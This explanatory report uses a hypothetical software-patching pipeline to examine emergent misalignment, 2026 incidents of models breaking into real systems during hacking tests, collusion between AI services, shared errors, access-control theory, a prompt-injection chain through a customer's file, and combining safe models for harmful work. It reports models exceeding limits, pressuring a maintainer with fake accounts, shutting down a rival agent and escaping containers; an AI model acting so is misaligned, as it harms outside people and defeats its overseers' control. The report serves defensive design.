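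Small details of the training data matter too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed harmful advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, and only one of its six small models became noticeably misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. The paper attributes this largely to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. When the lengths were similar, further training could make the models misaligned again.

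Repairing an affected model may not remove the misalignment completely. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common remedies made the behaviour rarer, though it could still reappear in certain contexts, some of them innocuous. A company could test a repaired model, find nothing wrong and then see the old behaviour in use.

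The choice of test also matters. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 data sets. They found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. The parser company therefore can't use one overall score to determine whether fine-tuning has made its patch writer deceptive or merely rude. The eight kinds include deception and dangerous content, but the company would need its own tests for hidden flaws in patches and attempts to exceed permissions.

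Emergent misalignment is a good reason to retest a component on unrelated tasks after every round of fine-tuning, but a much weaker reason to avoid specialised models, because careful developers can usually prevent it. The company could also avoid the problem by using a prompt to give an unmodified general model a limited role, but it would then depend on the model to follow the prompt.

### Tests that reached real systems

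In 2026, several models went far outside their assigned tasks during tests of their hacking abilities. Developers often run these tests as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during such exercises. The testers had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. The table shows what happened.

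| Model | Outcome | How the model treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
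| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Decided that the internet was a replica, and stopped once it realised its mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It changed its view after replaying parts of the incidents. When investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. In other replays, investigators added clearer evidence to the task itself that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

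Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue, and that they had recklessly pursued their tasks despite the risk of harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they had done. It believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had given the models internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* explains that it also disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the affected runs to Mythos 5, out of 43. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious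 code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

AISI had made two further mistakes. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the exercises with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also not instructed the models to avoid manipulating people, because they thought alignment training made such an instruction unnecessary.

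In Anthropic's tests a barrier failed, and in AISI's there was no barrier between the model and the internet. Neither group had specifically forbidden what the models went on to do, so the incidents show that models may not infer sensible limits on their own. They don't show what the models would have done if the limits had been stated clearly.

### Instructions and barriers

AISI's investigators later tested clearer limits. During long tasks, a model regularly condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack on the open-source project, edited it, and let the model continue on a simulated internet.

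The investigators made up to 16 edits indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet when the investigators stopped and asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When they finally added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

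The explicit instruction therefore worked far better than the evidence, but not well enough to rely on. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Mythos 5 might also have obeyed more often if the ban had been in its original instructions, where people would normally put it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its assignment in every trial with safety instructions. How well a written limit works depends on the model and the situation, so the company cannot assume that good results will carry over.

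Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with a stated target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
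| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. The investigators could not tell how much of the improvement was real and how much came from recognising the test. GPT-5.5's perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks, because when the model held back, it reasoned mostly about practical obstacles and not about harm or the limits of the task. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is hard to interpret because the model concluded in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fake, so it might behave differently on a real network.

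A barrier, such as an account that cannot read the private tests, works whatever the model tries to do. An instruction is less reliable because it is only one of many influences on the model's behavior, including its tendency to try to finish the task.

The company can also turn some task limits into barriers. For example, it can send its report checker's output through a small program that passes only a verdict and a severity rating to the next service and discards everything else.

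Barriers cannot always replace good behaviour. A responder needs permission to disconnect machines, and the permission system cannot check whether the responder has chosen the right one. Models may also get past a barrier that people believed was sound, as OpenAI's models did when they bypassed isolation controls during tests. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench benchmark measures how well agents can break out of the containers that testers use.

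Researchers disagree about whether containment or alignment deserves more attention. After one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) described one group that blamed weak containment and another that blamed the model's alignment. Anthropic and AISI both want to improve alignment too, but AISI (2026) insists that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The parser company should also put containment first, because it can improve its own barriers this week but must wait for someone else to improve the model.

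### How well each limit can be checked

Permissions are the easiest limit to verify. The company can list what each service may read, write and run, and test those limits without using a model. For example, before every run, a short script inside the scanner's container could try to contact an outside address and cancel the run if the connection succeeded. A check like this would probably have caught the fault in Anthropic's test environments. But people still have to do the checking. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

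Limits on the task are harder to verify, because the company can only measure how often a model keeps to them. If its report checker stays within its task in all *n* test runs, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 perfect runs, the checker could still fail about three times in the next thousand. This estimate assumes that real work resembles the tests and that the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. The company should therefore keep checking the records after it starts using the service. It should check the service's actions as well as its reasoning, since one of Anthropic's monitors judged Mythos 5's attack harmless because of the model's reasoning.

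Limits on knowledge are the hardest to verify. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may have prompted it badly or given it too little time. Michaud and colleagues used a stricter test when they retrained their pruned networks to see whether the unwanted skill came back. The company could try this on a small model that it runs itself. It has less freedom to retrain a rented model, and should assume that any strong general model it rents can write exploits, even if the model's role is small.

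## How much trust does dividing the work remove?

When one strong general model fills every role, whatever trust a company saves by dividing the work has to come from permissions and from services checking one another. The company can estimate the saving by giving each component two numbers, the chance that the component fails harmfully and the worst loss that its permissions allow:

expected loss = sum over all components of (chance of harmful failure × worst loss)

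The sum is a high estimate, because most failures do less damage than the worst one possible. It is still a reasonable measure of the trust a company needs, because the more damage a component's failure could do, the more the company has to trust that component.

### The orchestrator's share

The table gives invented figures for one release of the parser, where a loss of 100 stands for shipping a back door to every customer. Each service fails twice as often as the general agent, perhaps because it has less information about the job, but it can do only a twentieth of the damage.

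| Design | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One general agent | 1% × 100 | 1.0 |
| Five services, ignoring the orchestrator | 5 × 2% × 5 | 0.5 |
| Five services and a powerful orchestrator | 0.5 + 1% × 80 | 1.3 |
| Five services and a limited orchestrator | 0.5 + 1% × 20 | 0.7 |

Dividing the work halves the expected loss if the company leaves out the orchestrator. If the orchestrator can do 80% of the damage that the general agent could, the divided system is worse than the single agent. With these failure rates, the two designs break even when the orchestrator's worst loss is 50, so division helps only if no coordinating part keeps most of the power.

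An orchestrator's worst loss could be 80 if the deployer releases any change the orchestrator describes as tested. The company can fix this by having the tester sign its results with a digital key and the deployer check the signature. The orchestrator can still delay repairs, send work to the wrong service or waste the budget, but it can no longer send an untested change to customers.

The company could get the same reduction by cutting the orchestrator's failure rate from 1% to 0.25%. It would need 1,200 perfect test runs to be confident of that, because *n* perfect runs put the true rate below about 3/*n*. Checking a signature, by contrast, takes a few lines of ordinary code.

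Somebody also has to control the account that sets permissions, and an attacker who took it over could remove every limit. Both designs need such an account, so it does not favour either, but it may well require more trust than any other part of the system.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose the tester misses 10% of bad patches, and the company adds a critic that also misses 10%. The chance that a bad patch gets past both is:

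chance that the tester misses it × chance that the critic misses it, given that the tester did

If the tester and the critic each miss 10% of bad patches and make their mistakes independently, 10% × 10%, or 1%, of bad patches get past both. But if the critic misses 60% of the patches that the tester missed, 10% × 60%, or 6%, get past both. Out of 1,000 bad patches, the tester lets 100 through. An independent critic would catch 90 of those, while a critic that misses 60% of them would catch 40.

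This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail together because they share a model, training data or an input. To detect it, the company would have to give the tester and the critic the same bad patches and compare their mistakes. Testing the critic alone would not reveal it, because the critic misses 10% of bad patches whether or not its mistakes overlap with the tester's. If the company planted 1,000 bad patches, the tester would miss about 100, which is enough to estimate the critic's miss rate on those patches to within about ten percentage points.

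Common causes also affect the expected loss, because some harms need two failures. A back door reaches customers only if the patch writer inserts it and the tester passes it. Suppose that costs a further 100, on top of the 0.7 for services with a limited orchestrator. If each fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.04% of releases, and the total rises only to 0.74. If the tester fails in 60% of the cases where the patch writer does, both fail in 1.2% of releases and the total is 1.9, nearly twice the figure for the single agent. In this example the company gains from dividing the work only if that overlap is below 15%. (Services can also cause harm through what they pass to one another when none of them has failed, and the sum leaves that out.)

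A shared input can cause the same problem as a shared model. If a patch writer and a tester both relied on the scanner's report about a frame with 65,536 slices, both might overlook a frame with 65,537. The tester in the parser example never sees the report, so it has some chance of trying 65,537.

Barriers can also fail together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all the tests in which its models broke into real systems. The models were supposed to have no internet access, so the worst possible loss outside those tests should have been zero. Running more models in the same environments would not have improved safety.

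Anthropic's search for further incidents relied less on a single method. After its first search missed some relevant records, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for concrete signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it may share their blind spots. The scan does not depend on Claude's judgement, but it can miss incidents for other reasons.

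### How often language models share mistakes

The obvious way to get independent checks is to buy models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how different such models are. They used two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's with 349 models and Helm with 71, each covering more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer.

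| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, but only by about seven percentage points on HuggingFace and two on Helm. Accurate models shared more of their wrong answers than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

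The 60% on Helm and the 60% in the patch example measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched, so their figure does not show how often one model fails when another does. If a tester can only answer "pass" or "fail", two wrong answers about the same patch always match, so the company needs to know how often the mistakes fall on the same patches.

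An existing measure called *error consistency* does this. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if they were independent:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the patch example, the tester and critic miss the same 6% of the bad patches and catch the same 86%, so they agree on 92%. Two independent services with the same accuracy would agree on 82%. The error consistency is therefore (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

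In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They found that the mistakes of popular frontier models had become more similar as the models became more capable. This result is awkward for the company, which wants both strong models and independent checks.

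Similar models also mark each other's work generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of that is because better models get higher scores and also resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers.

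Kim and colleagues found that such errors occur when the judge would have got the question wrong itself. It accepts wrong answers that share its mistake and marks right answers as wrong, so it underrates models that are better than it is. If the company used a weak tester to check a strong patch writer's work, the tester would probably pass the mistakes they share and reject some good repairs that it did not understand.

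Newer models still seem to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so models with the correct answer were often outvoted.

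So the company should be wary of letting its critics vote on a patch. If any one critic could block a patch, three critics that each wrongly and independently reject 5% of good patches would hold up about 14% of them. A better rule is to let a critic block a patch if it produces evidence, such as a file that still crashes the repaired parser. The company can check the evidence by running the file, so one critic that has found a problem can overrule any number that have not.

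None of these studies tested models on reviewing patches. The leaderboards also probably contain some questions with wrong official answers. Good models that agreed on the right answer would all be marked wrong, which would exaggerate how many mistakes they share. But all three studies suggest that models from different developers make some of the same mistakes, so the company should not assume independence just because it has bought from two developers. It will probably gain more from a check that does not use a language model. A fuzzer, for instance, misses many flaws, but it cannot share the patch writer's misconceptions about the code.

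### Drexler's argument about collusion

A patch writer and a tester might also cooperate deliberately to get a back door through, which would be more alarming than sharing mistakes by accident. Drexler assumed, for the sake of argument, that superintelligent systems might have some reason to deceive people together, and listed five conditions that would make it hard for them to do so.

A dishonest patch writer needs more accomplices when more participants must all approve the patch. Adding four critics to a single tester, for example, raises the number from one to five.

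Dividing the work among many AI systems does not help much if a few colluders are enough. Collusion is fragile when it requires every system to take part, as it does when any one critic can stop a patch.

A group of critics is more likely to include an honest one if its members have different histories and opposed objectives. A critic rewarded only for finding faults has a reason to expose a back door.

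People who deal with each other repeatedly can build cooperation by rewarding partners who keep their side of a bargain. To do this, they have to remember earlier dealings and know what their partners did. A service that starts afresh each time and cannot see what other services did cannot build cooperation this way.

To collude, a willing service also needs to know that the others are willing and that they know it is willing. The company can make this harder by not telling a service which other services exist or what they have been asked to do.

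Drexler thought engineers would choose most of these arrangements anyway. They already use competing designs and independent reviewers, and it is natural to run a fixed model on many separate problems and give it only the information each problem requires. If he is right, the protection takes little extra effort, and adding more untrusted components can make the system safer.

He also replied to a worst case in which every system is intelligent enough to work out, from almost no information, that others like it exist and would choose to collude. He said such systems would also work out that the company was using systems *unlike* them, including judges and competitors with opposed roles, and would conclude that collusion was risky or impossible.

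That reply is much weaker if the same foundation model fills every role, because a service that guessed the other services were copies of itself would be right. The table shows how the five conditions fare.

| Condition | With one model in every role |
|---|---|
| Many participants | The company can require many approvals, but one defect in the model may affect all of them |
| No room for defectors | Any critic can still block a patch, but a copy is less likely to be the one that does |
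| Diversity | Mostly lost; the services have the same training and differ only in their prompts and inputs |
| Single, unseen decisions | Survives if the company resets every run and hides the other services' actions |
| Little common knowledge | Partly survives; the company can withhold details, but the model may guess that the others are copies |

A company that uses a single model for every role keeps only the conditions it can enforce from outside the model. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives a shorter list of what disrupts collusion: adversarial roles, diverse training and constrained communication. The company can still constrain communication, but it has adversarial roles only as far as the model follows a prompt telling it to be a critic. It could recover some diversity in training by using another developer's model as the tester, the role in which one honest refusal is most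 valuable.

Sharing a model does not guarantee cooperation, though. ITmedia's Japanese article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic put several Claude agents in a shared workspace where they competed for resources and good evaluations, and Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. This is some evidence that opposed objectives can make agents from the same family work against each other. But the company needs critics that report real faults, and a critic that wins by sabotaging the patch writer is another source of harm.

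Drexler agreed with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that people who expected robust collusion had not set out an explicit argument for it. Drexler's own case rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It is persuasive for the system he described, which has many separately developed parts, but most companies now build other kinds of systems.

### Limits and assurances

The company can reduce a component's expected loss by lowering the chance of failure or the worst loss. It can lower the worst loss itself by removing permissions, but for the chance of failure it relies largely on the developer's assurances that the model is well behaved.

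Assurances are hard to establish even for people with far better access than a customer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. Its supporting claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

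In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

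In the review, three researchers who had read the full internal case for a model's good behaviour still relied mostly on what the model was unable to do. This suggests that evidence of inability deserves more weight than evidence of good behaviour. However, the review concerns catastrophes rather than parsers, and it does not compare general agents with divided systems.

Limited ability lowers the worst loss much as limited permissions do, except that nobody chose the limit and it disappears as models improve. Suppose a general agent's permissions would allow a loss of 100, but the model is only skilled enough to cause 30. With a 1% chance of failure, the expected loss is 0.3. If the company upgrades to a model that can cause the full 100, the expected loss rises to 1.0, even though the new model is just as likely to fail as the old one. For a service whose permissions allow a loss of 5,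 the worst loss stays at 5 after the upgrade, provided the permissions hold.

This support is already shrinking. ITmedia reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

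Assurances would have to improve at least as quickly to make up for this, and there are reasons to doubt they will. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. Outsiders also see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The parser company cannot check such evidence, but it can try to read the private tests from the patch writer's account and see whether that fails.

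A company can rely less on a model's limited ability in security work than in most other work, because it buys a strong security model for its skill at breaking into things. That skill also makes the model more likely to escape from a container, as OpenAI's models did during testing. Other limits hardly depend on the model's skill. If the patch writer's container has never held the release key, a model that escapes still has to find the key somewhere else, and it cannot guess it. The company should therefore keep its most valuable keys and data off any machine the model could reach by escaping, to minimize the damage if the container fails.

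## How capabilities leak between composed services

Containers and withheld keys limit what each service can do alone, but services have to pass work to one another. An attacker may be able to use those hand-offs to get a result that no single service could produce and that the designer did not intend. This is called *capability leakage*. The parser company's loss calculation leaves it out because leakage can happen without any component failing.

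Capabilities leak between services in three ways. Information can pass from one service to another, as when the scanner includes part of a customer's file in its report and the patch writer reads it. One service can use its permissions on behalf of another, as when the deployer releases whatever change the orchestrator specifies. Services can also combine their abilities. For example, one model might explain a flaw, and another that could not have found the flaw might turn the explanation into an attack.

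### Predicting where a permission can go

Computer scientists have studied leaking permissions since the 1970s. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a computer system as a table called an *access matrix*. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's permissions over the object. Part of the parser company's matrix looks like this:

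| | Source code | Flaw reports | Proposed changes | Released program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | read | write | | |
| Patch writer | read | read | write | |
| Deployer | | | read | write |

The system also has commands that change the table. A command checks for certain permissions and, if they are present, adds or deletes permissions or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a file's owner might have a command that lets another program read the file. A command *leaks* a permission if it adds that permission to a cell that did not have it.

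Many leaks are harmless, because people share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing everyone trustworthy from the table before checking whether any sequence of commands could leak the permission to somebody else. If no sequence could, the table is *safe* for that permission.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can determine, for every system, whether it can leak a particular permission. Their proof uses the table of permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They represented each square of the tape as a subject, recorded the symbols and the machine's state as permissions, and wrote commands that copied the machine's steps. When the machine needed more tape, a command created another subject. The system leaks a particular permission exactly when the machine reaches its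 final state, and mathematicians had already proved that no procedure can predict this for every machine.

People can still prove that particular systems are safe. The difficulty depends on what the commands can do:

| What the services can do | Can the company check whether a permission could leak? |
|---|---|
| Nothing that changes permissions | Yes, by reading the table |
| Pass permissions around, but create nothing new | Yes, but the check may take impractically long |
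| Pass permissions around and create new services or files | No procedure works for every such system |

The company's services belong in the top row as long as only an administrator can change permissions. Drexler's full proposal includes services that build other services, so it belongs in the bottom row unless its designers restrict how a new service gets its permissions.

Harrison and colleagues also found a procedure for systems in which every command makes a single change, but they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about how hard this special case is.

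A more useful restriction is the *take-grant* model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) analysed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*. It represents programs and files as points in a graph, and permissions as arrows between them. A program with "take" permission over another point can copy that point's permissions, and a program with "grant" permission can pass its own permissions to that point. Programs can also create new points and give up permissions, but they cannot otherwise change the graph. As Bishop explains in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1990), a computer can then work out whether a program could ever obtain a permission, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

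In the model, if the patch writer can take permissions from the deployer, it can get permission to change the released program. Surprisingly, it can also get that permission if it can only *grant* permissions to the deployer, provided the deployer cooperates. The direction of a take or grant arrow therefore does not matter between cooperating programs. The company should treat any two services joined by such an arrow as if they shared all their permissions, and it would be wise to have no such arrows.

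Bishop also gives rules for how information can move without any change in permissions. If the scanner can write to a file that the patch writer can read, information can flow from one to the other. A single step like this is obvious, and software can find longer paths by applying the rules repeatedly. The company's matrix contains such a path, in which the scanner writes reports, the patch writer reads them and writes changes, and the deployer reads the changes and writes the released program. Something the scanner wrote can therefore affect what customers run, even though no permission leaks.

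The model is easy to analyse because its rules are so restrictive, and Bishop had to modify them to represent some security policies. A company that designs its services from scratch can choose permissions that fit the rules.

### The confused deputy

A service can also cause harm with permissions it holds legitimately. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run its compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

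The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy thought this happened because the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer and could not indicate which it was using. Tymshare could have made the compiler reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

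Hardy's solution was to replace the file name with an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Customers can then pass on only the permissions they have.

The parser company's deployer could become a confused deputy. Suppose the orchestrator tells it to release change 17, and the tester has signed a message confirming that change 17 passed. If the patch writer can still edit the change, it can replace the contents after the test, and the deployer will use its own permission to release something nobody tested. The tester should instead sign a digital fingerprint of the exact contents, so that the signed message both identifies the change and authorises its release, much like Hardy's reference. A small drawback is that the tester has to run again after any edit, even to a comment.

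### Secure parts, insecure whole

A system can leak secrets even if each of its parts keeps them. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives an example. Daryl McCullough, who co-wrote that report, had examined the problem earlier in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

Imagine two machines, A and B, that handle both secret and public messages. Each counts the secret messages it sends and receives until a public "stop" signal, then publicly announces whether the count is odd or even. On its own, A reveals nothing about the secret messages people send it, because it may have sent some too, and an observer who hears "odd" cannot tell who sent what. The same is true of B.

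If the two machines send their secret messages to each other, every message between them adds one to both counts. So if nobody else sends anything, they always make the same announcement. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", an observer knows that somebody outside has sent a secret message, which neither machine reveals on its own.

Feedback loops between services cause much of the leakage. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that secrecy properties of this kind generally survive when one system feeds another, but often fail when the second system's output also returns to the first. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that one standard property, non-interference, survives composition if there is no feedback.

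Brackin and colleagues describe a stricter property, *restrictiveness*, that still holds when systems are connected in loops. Roughly, it requires a system to respond to a public message the same way whether or not a secret message has just arrived. But a company can't assume that its software tools check for a property this strong. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that several practical tools enforce a condition that can fail when two programs that satisfy it run side by side.

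The parser company runs its patch writer and tester in a loop. The patch writer cannot read the private tests, but it receives a pass or fail result for each attempt. Each result reveals at most one bit, so 20 attempts could reveal enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. If the tester also returns the reasons for each result, it may reveal much more.

The company can return only "pass" or "fail" and limit the number of attempts. It will probably get fewer repairs this way because, as Shi and colleagues found, agents do better on a second attempt if they know why the first failed. The company has to decide how many repairs it will give up to keep its tests private.

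### From a customer's file to the released program

Suppose customers can send the company files that crash its program, and the scanner reads them. An attacker sends a file that really crashes the program and includes text that looks like an instruction from the company's engineers.

The scanner finds the flaw and quotes the text in its report as evidence. The report checker runs the file, detects the crash and correctly confirms the report. The patch writer repairs the flaw, but also follows the instruction in the quoted text and weakens an unrelated safety check. The tester finds that the crash is gone and the program still works, so the deployer releases the change.

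Together, the three services turned a stranger's text into a vulnerability in the released program, though none exceeded its permissions. The scanner reads outside files but cannot change code, the patch writer changes code but never sees outside files, and the deployer writes no code.

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. It works because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Conventional software uses different channels for the two, but as Mostafavi (2026) points out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, AI agents use ordinary language for data, instructions and messages to one another.

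The company could break the chain in several places:

| Where to break it | How | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Between the customer's file and the scanner | Let the scanner read only the company's code | The scanner misses flaws that customers' files would reveal |
| Between the scanner and the patch writer | Replace the written report with a fixed form | The patch writer loses the scanner's explanation |
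| Between the patch writer and the tester | Have a critic look for changes unrelated to the flaw | The critic rejects some good repairs and misses some bad ones |
| Between the tester and the deployer | Have a person approve every release | Updates reach customers later |

The fixed form is probably the best choice, because a conventional program can check it. Suppose its three fields specify a source file (out of 1,000), a line number (out of 10,000) and a kind of flaw (out of 20). There are 200 million ways to fill it in, so each form carries less than 28 bits, too few for four characters of ordinary text. An attacker who controls the scanner can still send the patch writer to the wrong line, but cannot tell it what to write there.

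Engineers call this a *typed message* because each field accepts only one type of value. The company has to apply it to the whole report. The report checker in the original design already returns only a verdict and a severity rating, but that doesn't help if the patch writer then receives the scanner's full text.

The form would make some repairs harder. For the FFmpeg flaw, it could record where the decoder writes outside its memory, but not that the number 65,535 has two meanings. The company could add fields that a conventional program fills in, such as the line where the crash happened, without letting free text through.

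It would also have to look for other paths. If the parser includes a library that outsiders wrote, the patch writer will read their comments in the source code. Removing the comments would close that path, but comments often explain what the code is supposed to do.

### Combining models that are safe alone

Typed messages do not help when an attacker connects the services outside the system that enforces them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether two language models could together do harmful work that neither would do alone. The stronger model refused harmful requests, while the weaker one rarely refused but often lacked the skill to carry them out. The researchers gave the stronger model a difficult, harmless part of the job and left the harmful part to the weaker model.

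In one experiment, models had to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. There were 100 programming problems, with three possible flaws for each. The table shows results for three of the weaker models working alone, using the better of two methods.

| Weaker model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

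Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, since it almost always refused. In another experiment, with 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% alone to 22% with Opus. Dividing each job into parts and giving them all to the same model usually worked much less well, so most of the gain came from combining different models.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models are very old, the tasks were artificial, and a language model, GPT-4, judged whether each program worked. But better refusal training would not necessarily stop the method, because it did not involve tricking the strong model into breaking its rules. Success also tended to rise as either model improved.

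Open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro can now do much more on their own, so attackers probably need a second model less often than in 2024. A second model may still help with the hardest tasks.

A service that is harmless on its own can supply the difficult part of an attack. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that can only explain information well but could still prepare complex material for a weaker model. Similarly, if the parser company removed its scanner's ability to write exploits, somebody could still give the scanner's reports to a model that can write them. The company can restrict who sees a report until customers have the fix, and it can test its scanner in combination with the best open models.

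The company would have to repeat those tests whenever a new model is released, because each one creates new combinations. Thirty models make 435 pairs, and the next release adds 30 more. Nobody can test them all thoroughly, so the company should concentrate on the strongest models that attackers can easily get.

### How attacks spread between agents

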